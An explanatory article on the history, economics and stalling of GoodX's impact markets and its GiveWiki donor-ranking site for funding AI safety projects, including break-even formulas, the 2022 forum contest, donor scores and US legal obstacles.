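# The winding down of GoodX's Impact Markets and its lessons for funding AI safety

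## What GoodX set out to build

GoodX, short for Good Exchange, was a small company that set out in 2022 to build a market for funding altruistic projects. Investors would pay for the work at the start, and larger funders would later pay for the projects that had turned out well. The company's co-founders included Dawn Drescher, who wrote most of its public explanations, and Dony Christie. In 2023 the team narrowed the market to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and rebuilt it as GiveWiki, a site that ranked projects by the track records of their donors. By early 2024 the team had found too few users and paused further growth, but kept the site online.

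The founders came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. A few large foundations supply much of the movement's money, and lone researchers and very young organisations often struggle to reach them. GoodX looked to startup finance for a solution. Its short statement of purpose, *Impact Markets*, describes an attempt to bring the benefits of startup equity, such as seed investment and a stake for employees, to nonprofits. GoodX itself was a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and on a profile page Drescher asked supporters for investment in preference to donations.

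### How a payment moves through the market

The market has three roles. A project is a specific piece of work, such as a paper or a course, together with the people who will do it. A seed investor pays for the project at the start in return for a share of any later reward. A retroactive funder, usually a foundation or a rich donor, pays for work after it has succeeded.

A researcher unknown to any foundation might need $10,000 to live on while she writes a paper. She issues an impact certificate, a tradable claim on any retroactive funding the paper may receive, and sells it to a seed investor for $10,000. If the paper never appears, the investor loses the money and the retroactive funder spends nothing. If it does appear and a retroactive funder thinks well of it, the funder buys the certificate from whoever holds it by then, either the seed investor or a later buyer. If several people hold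 shares, they split the price in proportion, and the researcher receives part of it if she kept a share.

How much must the funder pay? Suppose that everyone gives the paper a 10% chance of success. An investor who backs ten such projects spends $100,000 and can expect one of them to succeed, so that one has to bring in $100,000 for the investor merely to break even. In general:

payout = cost / probability of success

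A real investor wants somewhat more than $100,000. If the payout comes a year later and the money could have earned 10% elsewhere, the figure rises to $110,000. If the researcher keeps a fifth of the certificate, the whole certificate has to sell for $125,000 for the investor's four fifths to return $100,000.

A funder who pays $100,000 for a good paper that cost $10,000 to produce spends no more than a foundation that makes grants in advance with the same 10% odds, because the foundation would have to fund ten projects to get one good paper. When the funder and the investor see the same odds, the market shifts the risk from the funder to the investor and saves nobody any money. Any saving has to come from a difference between them. For example, an investor who has shared an office with the researcher may correctly put her chances at 20%. That investor breaks even at $50,000, so any price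 between $50,000 and $100,000 leaves both sides better off than they would have been without each other.

In *Impact Markets: The Annoying Details*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) makes the same argument on a larger scale. He imagines malaria charities that each want $1 million. A foundation can pick a successful one a quarter of the time, and a savvy investor can do so half the time. The foundation would spend an average of $4 million per success and the investor $2 million, so the two should agree on a price between those amounts.

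The investor's advantage can also lie in lower costs, because someone who already knows the researcher does not have to spend weeks checking her out. Both advantages fit into one condition. Write C for what a party spends on each project it backs, checking included, p for the chance of success that party can count on, and r for the return the investor could earn elsewhere over the same period. A deal is possible when

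C(investor) × (1 + r) / p(investor) < C(funder) / p(funder)

The left side is the lowest price the investor can accept, and the right side is what a success would have cost the funder through ordinary grants. For a project that nearly always works, the two sides are almost equal. If a funder expects a $10,000 project to succeed nine times in ten, a success costs about $11,100 in grants, and even an investor with perfect foresight could earn no more than 11%.

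### Where the idea came from

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed certificates of impact in 2014. *Certificate of impact*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his scheme. A person or organisation that has finished good work obtains a certificate for it and sells the certificate. The buyer may then claim credit for the impact, and the seller must acknowledge the sale. In 2015 Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace tried the idea out in a small purchasing programme, for which Christiano had announced $10,000 of experimental funding.

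A second version came from the cryptocurrency world in July 2021, when a group of writers working with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed what they called retroactive public goods funding. They wanted a collectively run body, the Results Oracle, to assess completed projects and send money to those with high social value. The Oracle could pay the people responsible directly, or it could promise a minimum price for a project's token, which people would trade based on their guesses about the Oracle's verdict. Optimism, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, later put the scheme into practice. The proposal's premise, as Optimism's *RetroPGF2* words it, is that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be.

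Drescher published GoodX's own design in March 2022. It kept Christiano's certificates and Buterin's emphasis on judging finished work, but dropped the sale of credit. A GoodX certificate conferred only a right to a share of any retroactive funding. Alexander explains why credit is hard to sell. A biologist who discovers a malaria drug gains a reputation for brilliance, which no contract can transfer to an investor, and the public would disapprove of a billionaire who claimed to have built a water pump that a Kenyan teenager had built. Without credit, the certificate became an ordinary agreement about splitting a prize. GoodX also wanted each certificate to name a specific piece of work, its dates and everyone with a claim on it, so that nobody could sell the same achievement twice under different descriptions.

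### GoodX's case for the market

Half of the case for retroactive funding is that it reduces the funder's workload. A retroactive funder only has to recognise which projects worked, whereas someone who gives grants in advance has to predict which ones will. Alexander offers penicillin and flying cars as examples of how easy that recognition can be. *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally* (Drescher, 2023) makes the point more carefully with the example of a book. Before the book is written, a funder doesn't know whether it will be finished or how much good it would do. Once it exists, the funder still has to judge how much good it will do, which is hard, but no longer has to assess the author's stamina or plan. GoodX expected this to widen the pool of people whom foundations could hire as evaluators, since they would need to understand what is valuable but would not also need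 a talent for picking founders.

The other half concerns reach, because good founders live in many countries, speak many languages and move in separate social circles, and the staff of a few foundations in Berkeley or London will never meet most of them. But somebody with money to invest probably already knows them. According to GoodX's 2023 talk *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, early-stage venture capital works the same way, because the big firms would like to put the first $100,000 into every future giant company but cannot identify those companies so early, and so leave the first investment to business angels, friends and family.

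The team estimated how much a market would improve on existing funding by multiplying guesses for six benefits, including a gain of 1 to 10 times from investors' wider social circles and 1 to 3 times from crossing language barriers. The result was an improvement of between 60 and 11,000 times. Drescher rightly did not put much trust in it. All six ranges started at 1, so the model could not show that a market might do harm or cost more than it saved.

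One of the six guesses also fits poorly with the rest of the argument. The model allowed for up to 20 times as much seed funding as before, because prize contests sometimes attract investment worth 50 times the prize. But investors who together spend 50 times the prize lose nearly all their money. That part of the benefit would therefore come from people who overrate their own judgement, with new ones replacing those who give up, whereas the break-even rule describes investors who can work out whether they should expect to make a profit.

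### What the case depends on

Most of all it depends on a credible buyer at the end. Investors will buy certificates only if they expect a retroactive funder to buy them later, and Alexander saw how hard it would be to persuade them of this when it had never happened before. The break-even rule shows how much the doubt costs. An investor who is unsure whether the funder will pay has to divide by that probability as well:

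payout = cost / (probability of success × probability that the funder pays)

The investor who rightly gives the $10,000 paper a 20% chance could break even by selling at $50,000 if the funder were certain to buy. If there is only an even chance that the funder will still be buying when the paper is done, the break-even price doubles to $100,000. A success would have cost the funder the same amount in ordinary grants, so the doubt cancels the whole advantage of knowing the researcher.

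Alexander points out that if a funder promises a fixed prize fund of $1 million and investors put in $10 million between them, they will on average get back a tenth of their money, however good the projects are. A very large foundation could instead promise to buy everything that meets its standard, but a new chief executive or a change of priorities could then ruin investors who had chosen well. He would prefer to have many funders, so that losing one or two hardly mattered, but he recognises that this describes a mature market better than a way of starting one.

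A funder could announce a prize, wait for the work to appear, and then spend the money on something else. Drescher answers that nobody would trust such a funder twice, and suggests that new funders start with small prizes or put the money in escrow with a third party, who releases it on agreed terms. But the risk to reputation deters only a funder who has money and intends to keep funding. Escrow would also protect investors against a funder who goes broke, though the funder could not keep that money invested.

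Optimism's experience suggests that paying for past work does not by itself attract people to fund future work. Retroactive funding caught on in the crypto world. *Retroactive Funding* (Owocki 2026), an assessment published by the crypto funding platform Gitcoin, reports that Optimism alone has allocated more than 60 million of its tokens this way. But after its second round, Optimism noted how surprised many projects were at their rewards, and concluded that the expected cycle, in which investors put up money early because they foresee a reward, had not yet formed.

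In early 2022, finding a credible buyer seemed plausible. Effective altruism was in a funding overhang, meaning that funders had more money than they could find good projects to spend it on. Alexander could name two candidates big enough to pay for every deserving project in a young market: the foundation Open Philanthropy, and the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

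GoodX also needed investors who knew more than the funders and would make the effort to use that knowledge. Small projects give them little incentive to do so. If the investor in the example sells at $75,000, halfway between the two sides' limits, the expected revenue is a fifth of that, or $15,000. Subtracting the $10,000 outlay leaves an expected profit of $5,000, which has to cover the investor's research, the paperwork and the risk. Manifund, a charity that built its own impact market with Alexander, later came to doubt this premise. Its *What happened to impact markets* reports that people with the skills of an angel investor are scarce and that impact markets are not worth the added complexity at small scale, though Manifund still considers them the best system it knows for coordinating philanthropy at large scale.

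The funder has to be able to tell good work from bad at a reasonable cost, and to refuse payment for reckless gambles that happened to succeed.

### Why AI safety looked suitable

Vetting a project costs a foundation roughly the same whether the grant is large or small. If it takes $5,000 of staff time, that is 0.5% of a $1 million grant but 50% of a $10,000 one. Drescher observes that larger funders generally will not spend much more on vetting a project than on funding it, so they have to ignore projects below a certain size.

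AI safety seemed to have many projects of that size. According to *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, Open Philanthropy had the capacity to research grants of more than $1 million, or possibly $100,000. Below $1 million, the total it gave began to fall, and below $50,000, so did the number of grants. Meanwhile, some AI safety projects were struggling to raise $2,000. This is GoodX's own reading of the field, from a talk seeking users and investors, and it doesn't show how many of the underfunded projects deserved money. It is still plausible that some projects went short because they were too small for a large funder to research. Drescher thought impact markets best suited such projects, along with those too new for a foundation to judge. She did not expect the market to replace ordinary grants for established organisations or for projects that need a lot of money from the beginning.

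The work also came in convenient units. An independent researcher produces papers and articles that have an end date and that an evaluator can read, whereas an organisation does many things at once and its work has no end date. A market limited to one field needs evaluators from only that field.

Recognising success is harder in AI safety than the penicillin example suggests. A funder can see at once that a paper on detecting deception in AI models is competent, but may need years to find out whether it made any system safer. Waiting for this better evidence raises the price the funder must pay investors. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere, and who would have accepted $100,000 on the day the paper came out, would need about $161,000 five years later.

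## What GoodX ran, from a prize contest to donor scores

GoodX's first working version of the market had no investors. In May 2022 the team launched a simple website and announced a contest for posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Authors could issue an impact certificate for a post, and the team would act as the retroactive funder. Because selling shares to seed investors might have broken securities law, the rules barred authors from taking money in advance.

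### The contest of summer 2022

Drescher and Brooks (2022) announced a budget of about $10,000. Any forum post from May or June could enter, including posts written before their authors had heard of the contest. The judges were Drescher, Christie and their colleague Matt Brooks. They planned to assess the entries in July and then offer to buy a percentage of the certificate for each post they liked. Authors could refuse or bargain. The team wanted a small trial that it could watch closely and correct. Forum posts suited this because they are finished texts that the forum's moderators have already let through.

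To turn their opinions into prices, the judges began with a tool for estimating how many times more valuable one item is than another. Drescher recalls in *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* that she found she already had rough ratios in her head, so she typed them straight into a spreadsheet. The judges averaged their ratings and converted them to dollars by estimating the money and time needed to commission a post of the same quality. They calculated that buying about 20% of every certificate would use up the budget, so a post valued at $5,000 brought its author an offer of $1,000. The team chose nine posts to reward, on subjects from training health workers to the slow spread of good conversations about advanced AI among machine learning researchers. If the offers used the full $10,000, they averaged about $1,100.

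Most authors accepted, which surprised Drescher, because authors she had approached earlier had thought too highly of their work's long-run value to sell at such prices. One author negotiated a higher price. The contest showed that authors would issue certificates and sell part of them at a price based on replacement cost. The team shared the certificates it bought equally with Austin Chen and the prediction market company Manifold Markets.

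The contest did much less to prompt new work. Only three of the 20 valid entries (15%) were new, while the team had expected 40%. Drescher was fairly sure that the contest had prompted those three. If the team spent its whole budget, it paid about $3,300 for each new post, not counting the judges' time. While the contest was still running, Alexander wrote in *Impact Markets: The Annoying Details* that it was equivalent to giving prizes for good forum posts. He expected it at best to encourage a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway.

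Drescher concluded that the market needed seed investment after all, partly because it gives later buyers some evidence that the work would not have happened without the money. An author who sells a large share cheaply before starting probably needs the money. This evidence is imperfect, since an author who would have written the post anyway may also like to be paid early, but it is better than a publication date, which was all the judges had.

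### The objection about harmful gambles

Under the contest announcement, a forum member who posts as Ofer objected that the slogan "Pay for outcomes, not for promises" would encourage future funders to buy whatever had turned out well, however reckless it had been. Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) then explained the problem in full in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*. An investor gains if a project does good but loses no more if it does harm than if it achieves nothing, because the certificate is worth the same in both cases.

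Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing good that a retroactive funder would value at $100,000, and a 90% chance of doing $50,000 worth of harm. Its expected value to the world is

10% × $100,000 + 90% × (−$50,000) = −$35,000

The owner of the certificate receives $100,000 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, so the certificate is worth

10% × $100,000 + 90% × $0 = $10,000

If the project costs less than $10,000, an investor can expect to profit from funding it, even if everyone involved agrees that it should not go ahead. Ofer pointed out that short sellers, who bet on a price falling, would not correct this. The $10,000 is an accurate forecast of what the certificate will pay, so anyone who bets on a lower figure loses money on average.

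Ordinary grants carry a milder form of the same risk, since a bad project can get funded if one foundation misjudges it, but in the market it can get funded even if nobody does. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worried most about work on human-made threats to humanity's survival, where a well-meant project can publicise dangerous information or intensify the race between AI companies. They tentatively thought that launching impact markets would do more harm than good. They also noticed that the founders were in the same position as an investor. If the founders could later sell certificates for having built the market, they would profit if it succeeded and owe nothing if it failed, so Ofer and Cotton-Barratt wanted funders to pay for such work only in advance.

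The team's main answer was a valuation rule it called Attributed Impact. Under this rule, a retroactive funder never values a project at more than its expected value before it began. In the example, that ceiling is −$35,000, so the funder pays nothing even if the gamble succeeds. If every funder follows the rule and estimates the original odds correctly, the certificate is worthless from the start, which answers the objection.

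Both conditions are hard to meet. The project in the example would break even if its chance of success were one in three. A funder who has seen it succeed may well believe that the chance was one in two, which gives an expected value of $25,000. If investors foresee that mistake, the certificate is worth $2,500 at the start. The other condition fails if a single rich newcomer ignores the rule, because, as Ofer and Cotton-Barratt point out, the price depends on the most that any future funder will pay. If investors see a 20% chance that such a newcomer will appear and pay the full $100,000, the certificate is worth $2,000, however careful the other funders are.

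The team also relied on its control of the site, since it could hide or delete any certificate or shut down the whole market. It offered the two critics places on a curation committee, promised a working group on risks, and said it would not run another contest in July, though it let the current one finish. Finally, it argued that anyone with money and a Twitter following could already offer rewards for dangerous work. Ofer answered, it seems correctly, that most people who would use an impact market would not otherwise be trading in retroactive rewards, so a new market could still add to the danger.

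Another commenter proposed that each project put down a deposit, which a retroactive funder could destroy if the project turned out harmful. In the example, a deposit of a little over $11,000 would remove the profit, because a 90% chance of losing it outweighs the certificate's $10,000 value. But a deposit also discourages good but risky projects, and a rival market could attract traders by not asking for one. Others suggested compulsory insurance, with a trusted board to assess the damage afterwards. Drescher liked this idea.

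The team's safeguards were adequate for a contest with 20 entries. The judges could read everything, and they refused to reward one post that Drescher thought slightly more likely to do harm than good. The safeguards would have been much weaker in the large market the team hoped for, with many funders nobody had chosen and far too many certificates for three people to read.

### Scoring donors

By April 2023, when Drescher published her FAQ, GoodX had dropped certificates, partly for legal reasons. Its new platform, first called AI Safety Impact Markets and later GiveWiki, gave the investor's role to ordinary donors. Donors who backed good projects early would earn a reputation, and the site would give their choices more weight when recommending projects to people with less time or knowledge. Drescher told prospective users that a $100 donation might steer $100,000 from others this way. She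 also hoped large funders would reward the best donors with cash or with regranting budgets, which the donors could give away at their own discretion.

The donor score depended on how early a donor gave to a project, how much they gave, and how well evaluators later rated the project. *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)* illustrates this with two invented projects with three donors each. Alex gives first to Antiviral Algae, Avery second, and Ash last but with a large sum. Ryan gives early to Rainwater Refinement, River gives a lot, and Rowan comes in between. The evaluators later award 200 to the algae project and 100 to the rainwater project, which puts Ash first in the ranking and Alex second.

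To illustrate how the ranking works, suppose that in each project the large donor earns 45% of the evaluation, the early donor 40% and the remaining donor 15%.

| Donor | Project's evaluation | Share | Donor score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 200 | 45% | 90 | 1 |
| Alex | 200 | 40% | 80 | 2 |
| River | 100 | 45% | 45 | 3 |
| Ryan | 100 | 40% | 40 | 4 |
| Avery | 200 | 15% | 30 | 5 |
| Rowan | 100 | 15% | 15 | 6 |

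A donor who had backed both projects would have received the sum of the two scores. A donor who backed twenty projects, two of which succeeded, could therefore score as well as one who backed only those two, which favoured large foundations with many grants. In the FAQ, Drescher considered a different distortion, that one large, lucky early donation could keep a donor at the top for years. To address this, Drescher was trying out scores that ignored donation size or counted only the past year.

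GoodX then turned donors' reputations into recommendations. A project's support score added up its donations, taking into account how large and how early each one was and the donor's standing. GoodX measured standing by the donor's rank instead of the donor score, so moving up one place added one to a donor's weight. In the table, Ash would have a weight of 6 and Rowan a weight of 1. Ash's weight would still be 6 if a much larger donation had raised Ash's score from 90 to 9,000. Drescher reasoned that wealth is spread far more unequally than expertise, so a donor's money should not count in full.

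To stop a single donor from deciding a project's score, the site also ignored any donor who had more than 90% of the influence on that project. Suppose there are 92 ranked donors, so the top one has a weight of 92, and all donations are equally large and early. A project backed by the top donor and a donor with a weight of 10 scores only 10, because the top donor has just over 90% of the influence and is ignored. If the second donor has a weight of 11, both count and the project scores 103.

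The rule was a reasonable protection against sparse data, but it worked against the site's purpose. GoodX wanted to find young projects that one well-informed person had spotted first, which are the most likely to have a single dominant donor. Drescher acknowledged that a top donor's choice might not count until other donors had confirmed it.

### From scores to a market

GoodX planned the scores as the first of three phases. In the second, once the site had more than 100 monthly active users, GoodX would introduce impact credits as play money, and donors with high scores would use them to do some of the evaluating. In the third, people could sell the credits for dollars if the team could solve the legal problems. An impact credit was to be a standard unit, like a carbon credit, so that credits from different projects could trade on one market. Governments and other large buyers could place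 standing orders for credits, and profit-seeking investors would have a reason to fund projects early.

Moving to reputation had weakened the incentive to gamble on projects that might do harm, because donors could no longer make money on a project unless a funder offered prizes. The FAQ also told evaluators to ask how much they would pay to undo a harmful project, so they could count harm in a way that a certificate's price cannot. The third phase would have brought back the profit motive, and GoodX would then have needed a better answer to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt. GoodX was still in the first phase at the end of 2023.

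### How much use the site had

In May 2023, *Play Regrantor* (Drescher and Colbourn, 2023) invited people to influence up to $250,000 in donations. Only $50,000 of this was a firm commitment, from Greg Colbourn, for projects seeking a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work). The rest was the combined giving budget of donors who had said they were interested in using the site. That total grew through the year.

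| Date | Donors stating a budget | Combined budget |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | not stated | about $200,000, plus Colbourn's $50,000 |
| Early autumn 2023 | 38 | $391,000 |
| Later that autumn | about 50 | $614,401 |
| December 2023 | more than 50 | more than $700,000 |

These donors had told GoodX roughly how much they expected to give in a year, but none had promised to follow its advice. In a discussion of *AI Safety Impact Markets* on the forum LessWrong, Drescher guessed that donors would follow through on perhaps 10% of the $391,000. Divided among about 50 projects, that came to less than $1,000 each, though she thought the top projects might receive $10,000 or more. When the total stood at $614,401, GoodX again told users that they would probably redirect less than 10% of it. Only 14 users were then trying to inform the recommendations through their own donations.

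A second set of figures looks more impressive but reflects current use even less. *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* (Drescher, 2023) reports that the site had combined the donations of 220 donors to 88 projects by December 2023. But most of the data came from public records, including the grants of Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, and only 36 donors had entered their own donations or sent them in. Foundations had made the imported grants for their own reasons, often before GiveWiki existed. The site let donors record whose recommendation they had followed, so that GoodX could count the money it moved, but the totals GoodX announced in 2023 were for budgets and past donations.

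GoodX had more success signing up projects. The site listed 46 in early autumn, and by November it had 106 that were publicly visible and raising money. Joining took about five minutes for anyone who already had a funding application, and Drescher filled in some of the entries herself.

### The evaluations and top picks of 2023

GoodX finished its third round of evaluations in November 2023. In earlier rounds, three people could settle their views on a call. *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* (Drescher, 2023) reports that the team recruited ten outside evaluators for the third round, though some ran out of time. The evaluators were to score individual outputs, such as papers and recorded talks, and to distribute points among whole projects. Because there were far too many outputs, only two received more than two evaluations, and the team used the project points instead.

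FAR AI, a research organisation, ranked first of 21 projects with 1,768 points. AI Safety Events, which ran gatherings for researchers, came second with 1,457, and the lowest-ranked project received 96. The evaluators' written comments were often more informative than the scores. One evaluator had attended an AI Safety Events meeting and found it valuable for making contacts within the field but useless for bringing in newcomers. Another worried that a paper on improving the code that AI models write might have done harm by making AI more capable.

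The evaluation results affected the recommendations only indirectly, by determining the donor scores, which in turn determined each project's support score. AI Safety Events came second in the evaluation but missed the top recommendations because the site had recorded too few donations to it. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance came ninth with 490 points but tied with FAR AI for the highest support score. The ranking therefore measured how much donors with strong records had backed a project, and the project's own evaluation could have little effect.

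In December GoodX named FAR AI, the Simon Institute and the Alignment Research Center as its top three. Drescher warned that the order meant little, since 22 projects had support scores between 186 and 213. She also said that grants from professional funds had heavily influenced all three picks. The three highest-ranked donors were Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy backer of AI safety work. A donor who knew nothing about the field could still use the list to see which organisations the main funders trusted. But GoodX had set out to find good projects that those funders missed, and its top three mostly repeated their choices.

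The next few organizations were closer to the original aim. Drescher suggested Pour Demain, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk to donors who wanted less conventional options. Each had a support score of 209, and professional grantmakers in effective altruism accounted for only a minority of that support or none of it. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn together accounted for 39% of the influence on the Center on Long-Term Risk's score, and seven other donors accounted for the rest.

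The evaluators might also have failed to recognise the most valuable work. In the LessWrong discussion, an AI safety researcher objected that existing funders already favour incremental research that reliably produces something to show, and that another system looking for the same kind of evidence would draw people further away from important work with uncertain results. Drescher replied that the sums were too small to change anyone's research plans, and that the people she knew mostly faced a choice between a little extra money and leaving the field. That was a fair description in 2023, but it would have stopped being true if the site had attracted the money its third phase required.

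## Why the project stalled

Nobody at GoodX appears to have published a closing report. The fullest explanation is a short comment by Drescher on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post by Elizabeth, an independent researcher, listing projects that deserved more money. The comment dates from 2024, since Drescher wrote that GiveWiki started in "January of last year" and a Manifund employee in the same thread used "last year" for Manifund's 2023 regranting round.

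Drescher wrote that GoodX had given up certificates because the legal hurdles in the United States were too high. It had then spent 2023 struggling to find donors or grantmakers who wanted to use GiveWiki. Most of the grantmakers she was in touch with had lost their funding when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Others wanted to wait until the system was mature, and many smaller donors had no trouble finding good projects by themselves. The team would keep the platform running, but would probably have to wait for the next funding overhang.

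This is a founder's recollection, and she didn't say how many grantmakers the team had approached or how many gave each answer. The public record is consistent with her account. Drescher published eight forum posts about GiveWiki or retroactive funding between April and December 2023, then posted nothing until August 2025, when she began writing about other subjects. GoodX seems never to have announced that the site or the company had closed. By May 2026, Drescher was developing a mental health chatbot. A later version of her profile lists the charity evaluator among her past work and says she is looking for grantmaking roles. It still names retroactive funding as a method she would like to use.

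### The legal obstacles

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, which include company shares and many less obvious investments. Courts decide whether an arrangement is a security using the Howey test, which asks whether people put money into a common enterprise and expect a profit from the efforts of others. On LessWrong, Drescher applied the test to another person's scheme, in which a fundraiser that missed its target would refund its donors and pay them a bonus. She thought the scheme involved money and a common enterprise, sometimes an expectation of profit, and perhaps no reliance on the efforts of others. An impact certificate looks more like a security, because the seed investor pays $10,000, hopes to sell at a profit, and relies on the researcher to write the paper.

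If a certificate is a security, the researcher has to register the sale or find an exemption, and a site that brings buyers and sellers together may have to register as a broker-dealer. Drescher said that AngelList, a site where investors fund startups, had a no-action letter, in which the SEC's staff say they will not recommend enforcement against a particular arrangement. She did not expect GoodX to get one. She also thought a fight with the SEC would be very expensive even for the winner, so a good legal argument might not have helped much.

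Legal costs burden small projects the most, and those were the projects GoodX wanted to serve. If a lawyer charged $5,000 to prepare the sale of a $10,000 certificate, the investor's break-even price would rise by half. The team could have stayed out of the American market, but Drescher considered it too important to effective altruism and AI safety to ignore.

Despite these obstacles, Manifund set up a market around Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest, which Alexander describes in a passage reproduced in the wiki entry *Open Philanthropy*. An author who saw a 10% chance of winning a $50,000 prize could sell the rights for $7,500 to somebody who put the chance at 20%. Anyone could sell, but only accredited investors, mostly people above a legal threshold of income or wealth, could buy. That restriction would have hurt GoodX, because its case rested on investors who knew a researcher personally,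 and a former colleague often isn't rich. GoodX could perhaps have run a lawful market in certificates, but with much less of the local knowledge that was supposed to justify it.

The law explains why certificates ended and some of the delay in reaching the real-money phase. It doesn't directly explain GiveWiki's lack of users, because GoodX chose scores for their legal simplicity. But it may have contributed a good deal indirectly, because GoodX could not pitch a scoring system to investors who wanted a profit and had to rely on donors who would do the same research for reputation alone.

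### What a shared credit would have changed

GoodX planned to get around the problem with impact credits, commodities that a validator would issue once a project had met a standard. GoodX could fight the legal battle once, with carbon credits as a precedent, so that later projects wouldn't have to. If the battle cost $500,000, that would be $500 per project across 1,000 projects, but $10,000 per project across 50. In 2024 Drescher said that GoodX did not yet have the money to start.

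She described the task as registering the credits with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which mainly regulates derivatives, such as contracts to buy something at a fixed price next year. Its authority over spot trading, where people buy and sell the commodity itself, is narrower. The lawyer Malyshev mentions spot commodity markets as an area where the CFTC may not have exclusive jurisdiction. The agency can still punish fraud there. The law firm Katten reports a 2023 CFTC settlement with a trading firm over alleged fraud in physical commodities, without derivatives.

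A plain sale of finished credits might therefore have needed less from the CFTC than Drescher's wording implies. Seed investment is the harder case, because someone who pays for a project now in return for whatever credits a validator awards it in two years is still investing in other people's work in the hope of profit. That agreement could count as a security even if the credit does not, in which case GoodX would again have had to deal with the SEC.

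Drescher's other argument for credits was liquidity, meaning how easily a holder can sell at a predictable price. If there are 100 projects and 200 investors, and each investor knows enough to price two projects, then on average only four people can price any one certificate. A holder who needs cash may find that none of the four is buying, and any interested buyer will wonder what the seller knows about the project. If all 100 projects earn the same credit, all 200 investors trade in one market. Buyers have to trust the validator but don't need to evaluate individual projects.

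This improvement comes late in a project's life, because until the validator issues the credits, the seed investor holds a claim on a single project, which is about as hard to sell as a certificate. A common unit is also hard to define. A carbon credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide, but a validator of AI safety work would have to decide how many credits a paper on deception earns compared with a protest against AI development.

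Drescher pointed to the Impact Genome as a model. By her count, this database recognised 176 kinds of outcome, and she expected a fuller version to need several hundred. Trading would be thin again if each kind had its own credit, but a single shared credit would require somebody to set the exchange rates, and Drescher thought that estimating impact might be a near-impossible modelling task. She gave liquidity as a reason for the redesign but never blamed the lack of it for the halt. GoodX was still at the scoring stage when she wrote.

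### Buyers who had lost their money

The collapse of FTX eliminated the Future Fund, one of the two buyers that Alexander had considered big enough for a young market. This only partly explains GiveWiki's trouble, because FTX failed two months before GiveWiki began. The team launched a service for grantmakers when most of the grantmakers it knew had already lost their budgets. Some money was also still available for new ways of giving, such as Manifund's $1.5 million regranting round in 2023. Regranting and GiveWiki both let well-informed people steer other people's donations, but regranting gives budgets to chosen individuals, so donors do not have to trust a new scoring formula.

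The collapse probably did more damage to the market that GoodX hoped to build later, because it gave investors reason to doubt that any funder would still be there to pay. The break-even rule for a doubtful buyer can also include the wait. With p for the chance of success, q for the chance that the funder pays, and r for the yearly return the investor gives up over t years, it becomes

payout = cost × (1 + r)^t / (p × q)

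An investor who puts $20,000 into a project with an even chance of success needs a payout of $40,000 if it succeeds to break even, assuming the funder is certain to pay immediately. If there is only an even chance that the funder will pay, the required payout doubles to $80,000. A two-year wait at 10% a year raises it to $96,800.

| Chance that the funder pays | Paid at once | Paid after 2 years | Paid after 5 years |
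|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40,000 | $48,400 | $64,420 |
| 50% | $80,000 | $96,800 | $128,841 |
| 25% | $160,000 | $193,600 | $257,682 |

Delay costs the funder less than the table suggests, because a funder who pays in five years can keep the money invested until then. The funder gets no similar return to offset investors' doubts about being paid. The amount a funder must offer depends on how likely investors think payment is, so a funder who has the money and fully intends to pay must still offer twice as much if investors have just watched another funder go bankrupt. A reader made the same objection in a 2026 comment on *What happened to impact markets*, arguing that the incentive is weak unless people are certain that somebody will pay for good work.

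### Donors who did not need the site

GiveWiki offered donors recommendations to follow rather than certificates to buy. Donors who declined them may have distrusted the scores, enjoyed choosing for themselves or already had a favourite charity. Some of them might still have paid for a good paper once it existed. Low use of GiveWiki is some evidence about the demand for recommendations, but only indirect evidence about the demand for retroactive funding.

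Some potential users may also not have understood what the site was for. Elizabeth liked the idea of impact certificates and had recommended funding the people trying to make them work, but told Drescher that GiveWiki looked like just a list of charities and asked what else it did. Drescher replied with an explainer video and several paragraphs on price discovery, AngelList and the three phases. A casual visitor would have seen a ranking whose top entries, at the end of 2023, already had support from the big funders.

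The grantmakers who wanted to wait for a mature system may have been declining politely. If they meant it, GiveWiki faced a problem it could not solve alone. Its recommendations would improve only if donors with good judgement registered their donations, and those donors had little to gain until other people followed the recommendations. Each grantmaker had reason to wait, because those who joined later would get a better service with no extra effort or expense. But if everyone waited, the service would not improve.

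In a market with real payments, waiting would do more harm, because each additional funder makes investors more confident that somebody will pay. Suppose three funders each have an independent 50% chance of still buying when the $20,000 project is finished. The probability that at least one of them buys is 87.5%, and the required payout after two years falls from $96,800 to about $55,300. A funder who goes first has to pay the higher price. In practice, the real saving would be smaller because the chances are not independent, since funders in one movement often depend on the same few fortunes.

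Drescher's remark about smaller donors seems to conflict with GoodX's original case, which assumed that good small projects are hard to find. Part of the explanation is that a donor with $2,000 needs only one project and may already know the person running it. The shortage of money also made the search easier. If half the projects donors come across are good and still need money, a donor who looks at four has a 94% chance of finding at least one. If funders have already paid for most of the good ones, so that only one project in ten is good and still needs money, the chance falls to 34% and a search tool becomes much more useful.

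The same shortage also hurt the projects. Drescher knew AI safety researchers who were living on savings from earlier jobs, small grants or help from one another. Donors found them easily, but that doesn't mean the researchers had enough money.

### How little a project could expect

The lack of committed donors also gave projects little reason to make an effort. Drescher's guess that 10% of the $391,000 in stated budgets would reach about 50 projects works out at

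$391,000 × 10% / 50 = $782

The money would have been spread very unevenly around the average, since Drescher thought that the top projects might receive $10,000 each and that those at the bottom could probably expect nothing. If three projects had each received $10,000, the other 47 would have shared $9,100, or about $194 each.

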